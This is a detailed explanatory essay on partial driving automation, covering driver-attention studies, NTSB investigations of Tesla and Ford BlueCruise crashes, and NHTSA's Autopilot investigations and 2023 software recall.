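In the first two groups, drivers started out more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction then more than tripled. The last group was distracted for about a third of its Pilot Assist time from the start. The updates may have made the system smoother and led drivers to relax sooner, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

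The data cannot support that conclusion. The researchers had changed the training, so the last group heard more about the system's benefits, while the earlier groups heard more about its limits. They had also changed their recruitment rules, and the last group drove more than twice as much as either of the others. As the last column shows, the rise in the first two groups is based on only about an hour of Pilot Assist driving in one case and 36 minutes in the other. I trust the direction of these results, which other studies also found, much more than their size.

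<br>

Eye-movement data support the same conclusion. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 290 times that drivers switched Autopilot off in ordinary highway driving.

 

With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time. According to ScienceAlert, 22% of their glances down or at the centre screen for reasons unrelated to driving lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% with Autopilot off. A car at 70 mph covers about 200 feet in two seconds. Drivers did not make up for the longer glances away by looking at the road for longer in between. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* (Noble, Miles and colleagues, 2021) also found that drivers looked away for longer with automation active than when it was available but off.

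None of these studies randomly assigned drivers to use automation on a given stretch of road. Drivers may switch it on where driving is easy, and they might look away more on those stretches even without it. This could explain part of the difference between automated and manual driving, but it explains less of the change over weeks, unless drivers also began to choose easier roads.

Drivers' beliefs about the systems probably contribute too. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier IIHS survey in which drivers considered distracting activities safer with partial automation than without it. Names can encourage such beliefs. FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* describes a survey that gave more than 2,000 drivers only the names of five systems. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel and 6% thought a nap would be fine.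 Despite the headline, the survey covered drivers in general, so it measured what the name suggests to people rather than what Tesla owners know.

### What drivers learn from reminders

Carmakers try to counter inattention with alerts, but drivers also adapt to these. Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time, Autopilot measured attention by the turning force on the steering wheel. Its first alert was a silent message and a flashing blue light on the screen. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car added sounds and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

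The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 alerts. By the fourth week, alerts that ended at the silent stage were 26% more frequent per mile than in the first week, while alerts that went further were 64% less frequent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it made a noise. The share of time with no hands on the wheel around silent alerts rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

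Mueller and colleagues see some good news in this, because the alerts changed behaviour and long lapses became rarer. It is less clear whether the drivers became safer, because short lapses became more frequent and the researchers did not measure total inattention over whole trips.

The silent alert itself drew drivers' eyes off the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before the alert and only 56% of the time during it, mostly because they turned to the screen where the message appeared. About half of these alerts went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, since a resting hand may not turn the wheel enough for the sensor to register. Other drivers used a knee to trigger the sensor.

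Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. Averages can hide drivers like these, who may account for much of the risk. The cars also ran 12 different software versions during the study, and the researchers did not examine what difference these made.

### Drivers who kept watching

The best-known contrary evidence, also from MIT, is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), in which Lex Fridman and colleagues examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements. They identified more than 8,000 "tricky situations" and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or reacted in time. According to Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of cases and reacted promptly in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other", and the researchers found no slow reactions or missed hazards. They concluded that these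 drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they paid attention when they needed to.

Glances away from the road are only a proxy for danger. A driver who looks at a phone on an empty road but looks up before every awkward junction may be managing attention sensibly, which challenges the pessimistic view. Reagan and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which, after six weeks of practice, drivers showed a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all drivers stop paying attention.

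The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* objected that the research fell well short of showing that safety concerns about Autopilot were unfounded. Two features of the data support that objection. The sample consisted of disengagements, so it might have missed drivers who never noticed a hazard and got away with it. Tricky situations were also common, at roughly one for every 13 miles of Autopilot use (the drivers covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot). These drivers therefore got regular practice, whereas Bainbridge's argument concerns people who watch for something that almost never happens.

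Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which drivers using partial automation took up other activities and then did not recover from a rare, unexpected failure, even though they had been told to stay alert for one.

### When a better system is no safer

The rarity of failures matters because the risk depends on two things, how often the system fails and how often the driver misses the failure:

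uncaught failures per million miles = failures per million miles × share of failures the driver misses

In this invented example, a system fails critically once every 10,000 miles, or 100 times per million miles. The driver catches 95% of the failures, so five get through. Updates then make the system ten times as reliable, which cuts failures to 10 per million miles, but the driver has grown so used to good performance that they catch only half, so five still get through.

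| Illustrative system | Failures per million miles | Share the driver catches | Uncaught failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Five times as reliable | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Ten times as reliable | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Ten times as reliable, more attentive driver | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Twenty times as reliable, nobody watching | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| A hundred times as reliable, nobody watching | 1 | 0% | 1 |

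A tenfold drop in the car's failure rate can leave the risk unchanged if drivers pay less attention as failures become rarer, and a fivefold drop can double the risk if their attention falls quickly. An engineer who looked only at the failure rate would see progress in both cases.

The argument fails when attention falls more slowly than reliability rises. In the fourth row, the driver still catches 80% of failures, and the number of uncaught failures drops from five to two. The argument also fails once the system is reliable enough. The worst a driver can do is miss every failure, so in this example a system more than 20 times as reliable as the original is safer even if the driver is asleep. The danger is in between, when the system is reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention but not reliable enough to be safe without that attention.

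The simple formula treats all failures as equally easy to catch, but updates may remove the obvious ones first and leave those that give little warning. It also counts failures per mile, so the total can rise while the rate falls if people use a better system on more of their trips. Other factors it omits could reduce the risk. Better driver monitoring could keep the share of failures that drivers catch from falling as reliability improves, and the lockouts in the Tesla study became rarer as drivers learned to respond.

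The MIT finding of no missed hazards is consistent with every row in the table, because the study's drivers covered only about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. At five uncaught failures per million miles, the expected number over that distance is about 0.6.

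## What did crash investigators find?

A study that follows a few dozen drivers for a month will rarely record a failure that nobody catches. Crash investigators start with such failures and work back to their causes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected serious crashes on roads, railways and waterways. For each one, it determines a "probable cause", lists any contributing factors, and recommends changes.

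The NTSB cannot write regulations, order recalls or fine companies. After its latest completed investigation of driver assistance, it sent its recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the US Department of Transportation and told them it "would appreciate" a response within 90 days (NTSB, 2026). It also does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. When the agency attributes a crash to "overreliance", it is explaining how the crash happened and leaving the courts to decide who should pay.

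### Williston and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot controlling its steering and speed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, an oncoming truck turned left across the car's lanes towards a side road. The car, which was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, went under the trailer. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, and the driver died. Investigators found no sign that he had braked. The crash preceded Tesla's lockout for drivers who ignored warnings.

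Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and the car detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time, as the NTSB restated in its 2026 report. He probably touched the wheel for longer than that, since a resting hand may not register. The figure also doesn't show where he was looking.

Goldin's *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. The NTSB also criticised Autopilot's design, which let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla's own guidance warned against. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, the software could not recognise a truck crossing its path and did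 not slow the car.

The road was outside Autopilot's operating domain because vehicles could cross it, but the car let the driver use the system there. According to Goldin, the NTSB warned that drivers could keep misusing such systems unless the systems limited their use to suitable conditions.

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, approaching a left exit. The car's Autopilot software steered it out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and the exit lane. The car was speeding up when it hit the end of a concrete barrier, and its 38-year-old driver died.

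The car detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the 60 seconds before the crash, but not during the last six, according to TechYes' *Tesla autopilot fatal crash ntsb report*. By the steering sensor's measure, he was far more engaged than the Williston driver. But he was also playing a game on his phone during the drive, so a driver could satisfy the sensor for more than half of his last minute while paying little attention to the road.

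He also knew about this particular fault. ABC7 News reported that the car had steered towards the same spot on earlier trips and that he had taken control to stay in his lane. Explaining a system's limits to drivers is a common remedy for overreliance. This case counts against relying on that remedy, because he had learned the limit from experience and still crashed when he was distracted.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists Autopilot's steering first in the probable cause, followed by the driver's lack of response due to distraction and overreliance. It lists Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020) quotes the agency's complaint that, despite known limitations, "Tesla does not restrict where Autopilot can be used."

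The crash was deadlier because an earlier one had wrecked the barrier's attenuator, a crushable cushion on the end facing traffic, and the state had not repaired it. Before finishing its main investigation, the NTSB (2019) found that systemic problems were behind the failure to repair it. The driver would probably have survived with a working attenuator, according to The Almanac.

The NTSB investigated two other Autopilot crashes. In January 2018 a Tesla ran into the back of a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California, without injuring anyone. In March 2019 a Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, struck a semitrailer that was crossing the highway. The trailer sheared off the roof, the driver died, and the car coasted for another 1,680 feet, according to the AI Incident Database. This was nearly how the Williston driver had died almost three years earlier. The NTSB inferred that the Culver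 City and Delray Beach drivers were disengaged because they failed to respond to an obvious hazard that an attentive person would have had time to avoid.

### What happened to the recommendations

After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to limit partial automation to the conditions it was designed for and to find a better way to check drivers' attention than measuring force on the steering wheel. After Mountain View, it focused more on the regulator. It issued nine recommendations and warned of insufficient federal oversight, according to CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020).

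The table combines the requests in the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* with the outcomes the agency recorded in March 2026. A recommendation is "open" if the recipient has not finished carrying it out.

| Recommendation | Recipient | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-41 | Six carmakers | Prevent use outside the operating domain | Tesla had not done so by 2020 |
| H-17-42 | Six carmakers | Monitor drivers more effectively | Open: five acceptable responses, one unacceptable |
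| H-17-37, -39 and -40 | Transport department and NHTSA | Define, record and report data on automation | Closed as unacceptable and replaced |
| H-20-2 | NHTSA | Evaluate Autopilot for safety defects | Open, with an acceptable response |
| H-20-3 | NHTSA | Develop driver-monitoring standards with SAE | Closed as acceptable and replaced; no US standard exists |
| H-20-4 | NHTSA | Require cars to meet those standards | Closed as acceptable and replaced; no requirement exists |

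At the Mountain View hearing in February 2020, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that five of the six carmakers had replied to the 2017 recommendations and that Tesla had not.

The NTSB rated H-20-3 and H-20-4 "acceptable" because NHTSA was still researching driver monitoring, and it replaced both with a single, more detailed recommendation. SAE International never answered a matching request to help develop the standards. NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that SAE had shown no interest and that the agency could do the work alone. Almost ten years after Williston, carmakers could still sell Level 2 cars in the United States without meeting any federal standard for driver monitoring.

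### BlueCruise and its two modes

Ford was not among the six carmakers because it did not yet make Level 2 cars. Its BlueCruise system works only on certain roads and has a camera facing the driver. The NTSB had been requesting both kinds of safeguard since 2017 and gave Ford credit for them. Even so, three people died in two crashes involving BlueCruise within nine days in 2024.

In both crashes, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on a highway at night. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away either time. Both cars had BlueCruise 1.0, the version Ford had installed at the factory, so the crashes are evidence about how well people supervise this kind of system even when no update has changed it since they learned to use it.

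In hands-free mode, the car relies on the camera to monitor the driver, while in hands-required mode it also checks for steering force. The car can switch modes during a trip. For example, if a driver in hands-free mode presses the accelerator and exceeds 80 mph, the car changes to hands-required mode and the instrument panel shows a different icon.

The San Antonio driver seems to have handled these changes well. Ford's data for ten minutes of his trip show several shifts between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice the car switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel, and he held it within two seconds each time. Those ten minutes ended five and a half minutes before the crash, so the data cannot rule out later confusion.

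In Philadelphia, the car entered hands-required mode 103 seconds before impact and hands-free mode 17 seconds later. The data do not show whether the driver or the car made each change. The driver later told police that the car had been in "auto drive" mode. The NTSB did not cite mode confusion as a cause of either crash.

### San Antonio: short glances at the road

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on its central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in the middle of the three lanes. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, where the limit was 70 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

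The NTSB concluded that the Ford driver had an adequate opportunity to notice the Honda and begin to avoid it, although a stopped car is harder to recognise on an empty highway. Drivers don't expect one there, and from a distance it looks much like a moving car. But the road was straight, dry and lit, the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds, and another driver had come upon it shortly before and changed lanes in time.

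The camera system recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Duration | Approximate distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds | 153 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 44 feet |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds | 175 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 44 feet |
| Screen | 1.0 second | 110 feet |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 22 feet |

He looked at the road for one second out of five. But a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second countdown to an alert, so Ford's software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. None of his glances at the screen exceeded the two seconds allowed by NHTSA's guidelines for in-car electronics.

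Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, uses a stricter test. To earn its top ratings, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. A system that met the Euro NCAP standard should have detected this.

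It is less certain that another warning would have saved the Honda's driver. The Ford had already sounded alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. The Ford's driver must have looked up after each alert, because looking up is what ended it, but he was soon looking at the screen again. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and he may have believed it. He had driven the car for almost 12,000 miles and understood what BlueCruise could do.

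### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the windscreen

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, on a stretch of Interstate 95 where roadworks had reduced the speed limit to 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help, according to the police report. A 23-year-old woman in a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

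According to data from the camera on the steering column, the driver looked straight ahead for the last five seconds before impact. But a photograph the car took two seconds before impact shows her left hand around a dark rectangular object, apparently a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The steering-column camera faced her, so its view did not include the space between the wheel and the windscreen.

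Investigators tested this in a stationary Mach-E at a Ford facility. They matched the seat, wheel and arm positions in the photograph and asked a volunteer to look at a phone held in the same place. The system classed him as looking at the road whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly classed him as looking away from the road.

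The NTSB concluded that this flaw would have let the driver use her phone without an alert. It could not prove that she was using it, because nobody had managed to extract the phone's data and the call records showed only that she wasn't talking or texting. An alert 26 seconds before the crash suggests that she had just looked away for at least five seconds. The agency thought she had probably held the phone there to avoid alerts, which would make this deliberate misuse.

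She was also drunk. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital test about three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania's legal limit is 0.08. Cannabis may have impaired her further. Prosecutors later charged her with homicide. The NTSB's probable cause finding cited her impairment first, then distraction stemming from overreliance and misuse. It listed her speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to its speed-limiting feature as contributing factors.

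That feature adjusts the car's cruising speed to the limits it reads from signs and maps, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. They could also set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, so even if it had been on, the car could have cruised at 65 mph in the 45 mph zone. If no other vehicle was in the way, an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the Elantra for almost eight seconds at 45 mph, compared with five at her actual speed.

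Alcohol was involved in the San Antonio crash too, but there the Honda's driver had been drinking. His blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped in a traffic lane. Police saw no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver, although Texas does not automatically require a blood test after a fatal crash. San Antonio is therefore stronger evidence about supervision than Philadelphia, because the Ford driver was apparently sober, knew the car and was doing something ordinary. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and going 27 mph over the limit, and might well have crashed in a car with no automation.

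Some people may use automation because they have been drinking. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, considers it obvious that people buy these systems to help them drive home drunk (quoted in Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer*). The two crashes don't show how common that is.

### Why the cars did not brake

The Mach-E had two systems that might have slowed it. Adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that sets the speed, brakes gently for traffic ahead. But above 65 mph, Ford designed it not to respond to any vehicle its sensors had never detected moving. At long range, sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason is dangerous on a highway. Ford's choice was reasonable in isolation, but Ford also allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Between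 65 and 80 mph, drivers could therefore take their hands off the wheel even though the cruise control would not brake for a car that was already stopped when the sensors detected it.

Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chair, complained that carmakers disclose their systems' weaknesses only in owner's manuals that many people don't read in full, Funk reported. The manual in this case warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

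The other system, automatic emergency braking, brakes hard when a collision seems imminent, but it acted only at the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia the sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest confidence level. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if the driver received it. Ford told investigators it would not expect the current generation of these sensors to recognise a stationary vehicle reliably at highway speed in the dark.

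Drivers could switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. The NTSB called this a safety risk because it removes a layer of protection when the driver may be paying less attention. But both drivers had left emergency braking on, so this flaw did not contribute to either crash.

Better automatic braking, which works whether or not the driver is watching, could have made a large difference. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least to start braking automatically at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB estimated that if a car going 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. The probability of serious or fatal injury would fall from roughly 76% to less than 1%.

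The NTSB asked Ford to detect repeated short glances and phones in the line of sight, to keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is in use, and to limit speeding more sensibly. It asked for these changes only in new vehicles, even though Ford had first sent BlueCruise to many owners as an update and might be able to fix some of the flaws the same way. Ford replied that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to Funk.

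### What a single crash can establish

Case investigations are good at showing how a safeguard fails, because this does not require a large sample. A few cases can show that a 0.2-second glance resets a timer, or that a camera cannot distinguish a driver looking at a phone from one looking at the road behind it. Investigators can repeat the phone test, and the flaw exists in every car with the same camera and software, whether or not it has caused a crash.

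Crash investigations provide weaker evidence about what would have happened without automation. Drivers without it also hit stopped cars while looking at screens, and no recording can show whether the San Antonio driver would have watched the road more closely if he had been steering. The NTSB inferred overreliance from his long glances, the earlier alerts and his knowledge of the system. That inference is sensible and fits the research on attention, but the evidence doesn't directly establish his state of mind.

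These investigations also cannot show how often partial automation causes or prevents crashes. The NTSB found overreliance in all six of the Level 2 crashes described here, but it chose to investigate crashes in which the automation was on and something had gone badly wrong. If a driver notices the fault and corrects it, there is no crash to investigate. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said at the 2026 hearing that these systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements". The evidence for her statement comes from comparisons of crash rates, since the two Ford crashes could not establish it.

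The evidence also depends heavily on the manufacturer. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB called. Crashes that nobody reports to the manufacturer may never enter the national count. Investigators also needed Ford's help to determine whether BlueCruise was on. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the most detailed data recorded nothing about the crash. In Philadelphia, the same type of module stored only two seconds of data before impact, so investigators could not tell whether a car that swerved out of the lane had hidden the Elantra until the last moment.

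### Katy, Texas

Early accounts of a crash can give the wrong impression of who was in control. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and drove into a house, killing a person inside. The driver had engaged FSD (Supervised), but that fact alone does not show that the software drove the car into the house.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) cites recovered data showing that the driver in the Katy crash had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right, but the car went straight on. The driver had taken back at least the decision about speed, so the crash is a poor example of a driver failing to step in.

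These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. It has not yet said why the driver floored the accelerator or whether the software was still steering when the car reached the end of the street.

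## What did the US safety regulator find, and did software recalls work?

NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, has powers that the NTSB lacks. It can order carmakers to recall unsafe vehicles and can demand data about a whole fleet. Its defect investigations usually start with a preliminary evaluation. If that evaluation supports the concern, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, which often comes before a recall. After a recall, it can open a recall query to check whether the remedy was adequate.

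Under US law, a car can have a safety defect even when everything in it works as designed. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report on its first Autopilot investigation, cites a 1975 court ruling that a risk from misuse may be a defect if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. NHTSA therefore had to judge how drivers would use Autopilot as well as how well it drove.

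### No defect found in 2017

NHTSA opened that first investigation about seven weeks after the fatal crash in Williston, Florida. It covered 43,781 cars, and in January 2017 the agency closed it without finding a defect.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot and the car's automatic emergency braking had both performed as designed. Emergency braking at the time was meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and none of the dozen carmakers the agency surveyed had designed theirs to brake for a vehicle crossing the road. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target.

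The agency also ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated. NHTSA decided that the company's precautions, which by then included locking out drivers who ignored warnings, appeared to address the unreasonable part of that risk.

The 2017 report also includes crash rates from before and after cars received Autosteer. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by almost 40% per mile. But according to a footnote, the rates covered all miles driven, whether or not Autopilot was on, so they cannot isolate its effect.

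Two of the agency's other judgements look mistaken in hindsight. It found that some crashes involved mode confusion, including some that followed accidental steering overrides, but considered them isolated events with different causes. It also treated the Williston driver's long distraction as uncommon. The truck had been visible for at least seven seconds, while most of the other crashes had developed in less than three.

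NHTSA wrote that closing the investigation did not rule out a defect, so it could return to the subject. It also acknowledged that drivers often don't read manuals, and that manufacturers must therefore "design with the inattentive driver in mind".

### What 956 crashes showed

In August 2021, NHTSA opened a second investigation because of eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

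NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the analysis. Investigators studied video, event recorders and data logs in depth for 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022. They relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions for another 510 from the following year, with video and logs for only some.

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
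| The Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently cancelled the steering by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| The cause was indeterminate | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its findings on the first three groups, which add up to 467 crashes. The 211 frontal collisions killed 14 people.

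For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view. An attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight.

Most drivers reacted very late or did nothing. Investigators could identify the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78% the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before impact.

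One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the Williston crash. In July 2023 a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

The agency noted that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own requirements for attention. Many of them failed to respond to hazards they had ample time to see. This pattern appeared across all of Tesla's models and hardware versions, which makes it much stronger evidence against the monitoring than a handful of cases would be.

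The 111 crashes that followed accidental overrides are the largest body of crash evidence on mode confusion in cars. The override turned off the automated steering but left the cruise control on. The car then drifted out of its lane, or left the road after a series of smaller steering inputs had changed its direction. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

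These crashes were much less severe than the frontal collisions. NHTSA recorded no deaths in the 111 crashes and one injury in the 55 it examined closely, compared with ten deaths and 49 injuries in the 143 frontal collisions it examined to the same standard. The 111 crashes are also only a rough count of confused drivers, because the logs record that steering went off and the driver failed to take over, but not what the driver believed. Someone looking at a phone may have had no belief about which functions were on. NHTSA wrote only that these drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly" switched Autosteer off, and it blamed a combination of inattention and Autopilot's design.

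About a quarter of the relevant crashes were now of a kind that NHTSA had dismissed as isolated in 2017. This is partly because the second investigation covered some two million cars, more than 46 times as many as the first. A fault that causes one or two crashes in a small fleet may not look like a pattern until the company has sold many more cars.

NHTSA argued that Tesla had built a system that depended on attentive drivers and had not done enough to keep them attentive. Its analysis does not establish that Autopilot made crashes more likely. The agency had no comparable set of crashes from manual driving, in which people also brake late or not at all, and it said gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate uncertain.

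### Why Autopilot stood out

To decide what "enough" meant, NHTSA sent questions to other makers of Level 2 systems and tested some of their cars. It compared how much the systems could do, where they worked, how easily drivers could turn them on and how they kept drivers involved. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on the driver's involvement with a system that would do a lot in many places.

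A light check on driver attention might be defensible alone, and so might smooth, firm steering. A light check may be enough for a system that steers weakly and often drops out, because the driver is often reminded that it needs help. A system that steers smoothly and firmly gives fewer reminders and needs a stronger check. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the mismatch as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

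Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer for themselves, and if they persisted, Autosteer switched off. In the other cars NHTSA tested, lane centring paused while the driver steered and then resumed without any further action. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage people from taking part in the driving. It also meant that a small correction, which an attentive driver ought to make, could switch Autosteer off.

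In 2017 NHTSA said the name "Autopilot" was outside the scope of its investigation, but it later also criticised the name for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Other companies mostly chose words such as "assist" or "team".

### The recall of two million cars

NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla agreed to a recall after several meetings. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed on 12 December, covers 2,031,220 cars, essentially every Tesla with Autosteer built for the US market up to that month. The defect it describes is that, in certain circumstances, Autosteer's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough "to prevent driver misuse".

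Tesla described three ways a driver might come to harm. The driver might be unprepared to intervene, might not recognise that the feature was off, or might not recognise that it was operating where it worked less well. The second is mode confusion, so Tesla treated it in the recall as a safety risk in its own right.

Tesla also wrote that it was "not concurring with the agency's analysis" and had agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation. NHTSA later said its findings were in line with Tesla's conclusion. Both statements can be true, because Tesla accepted that its controls might be insufficient but did not accept NHTSA's account of the crashes.

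The remedy was a software update with five parts. NHTSA lists them, and raises doubts about some, in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla.

| Problem | Change in the update | NHTSA's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | Optional setting that starts steering and cruise control with one pull of the stalk, so that an accidental override cancels both | Off by default in cars already on the road, and easy to switch off again |
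| Use away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | None specific to this part |
| Inattention just after switching on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed the check's sensitivity and timing |
| Continuing inattention | One-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera | None specific to this part |
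| Alerts that are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y | None specific to this part |

The first change addresses the cause of the confusion. When an override also cancels cruise control, the car slows noticeably, so a driver who is not looking at the screen can feel that something has changed.

But drivers had to find the setting in a menu and turn it on. Drivers who did not know that a firm nudge cancelled the steering most needed the protection, but they had little reason to look for it. NHTSA's testers found they could also change the setting while driving.

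Tesla delivered the update quickly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), about 90% of the cars had received it by the end of March 2024, less than four months after the filing, and almost 99% by the end of 2025. These percentages measure delivery, so they include any updated car whose owner never turned on the single-pull setting.

### Doubts about the remedy

NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April 2024, the same day it closed the investigation that led to the recall. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed accidental steering overrides, so all three original crash patterns still occurred after the fix.

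The 20 crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, because it may have prevented many others. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month, compared with 20 in four and a half months, or between four and five a month. The comparison can't establish that the remedy worked, because Tesla sent the update out gradually, crash reports can arrive months late, and NHTSA called its early count preliminary.

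Tests at the agency's own centre gave it further reason for doubt. Engineers covered the cabin camera, compared cars before and after the update, and found no difference in when the driver warnings began. This is a serious weakness when the camera cannot see the driver, though the test did not show how the new software behaves with a clear view.

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also questions updates that Tesla had sent out separately from the recall. One aimed to reduce crashes on wet roads and another dealt with high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes, both problems that NHTSA had raised during its investigation. A recall requires a company to declare a defect, write to owners and report how many cars it has fixed. If a company can repair the same kind of problem through an ordinary update, the public may never learn about it.

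A software recall is also less permanent than a physical repair, such as a new brake hose. Tesla had already adjusted one of the five changes when NHTSA wrote to it in May 2024. NHTSA did not state in the letter whether the adjustment made the check stricter or looser, and it asked Tesla to explain the adjustment.

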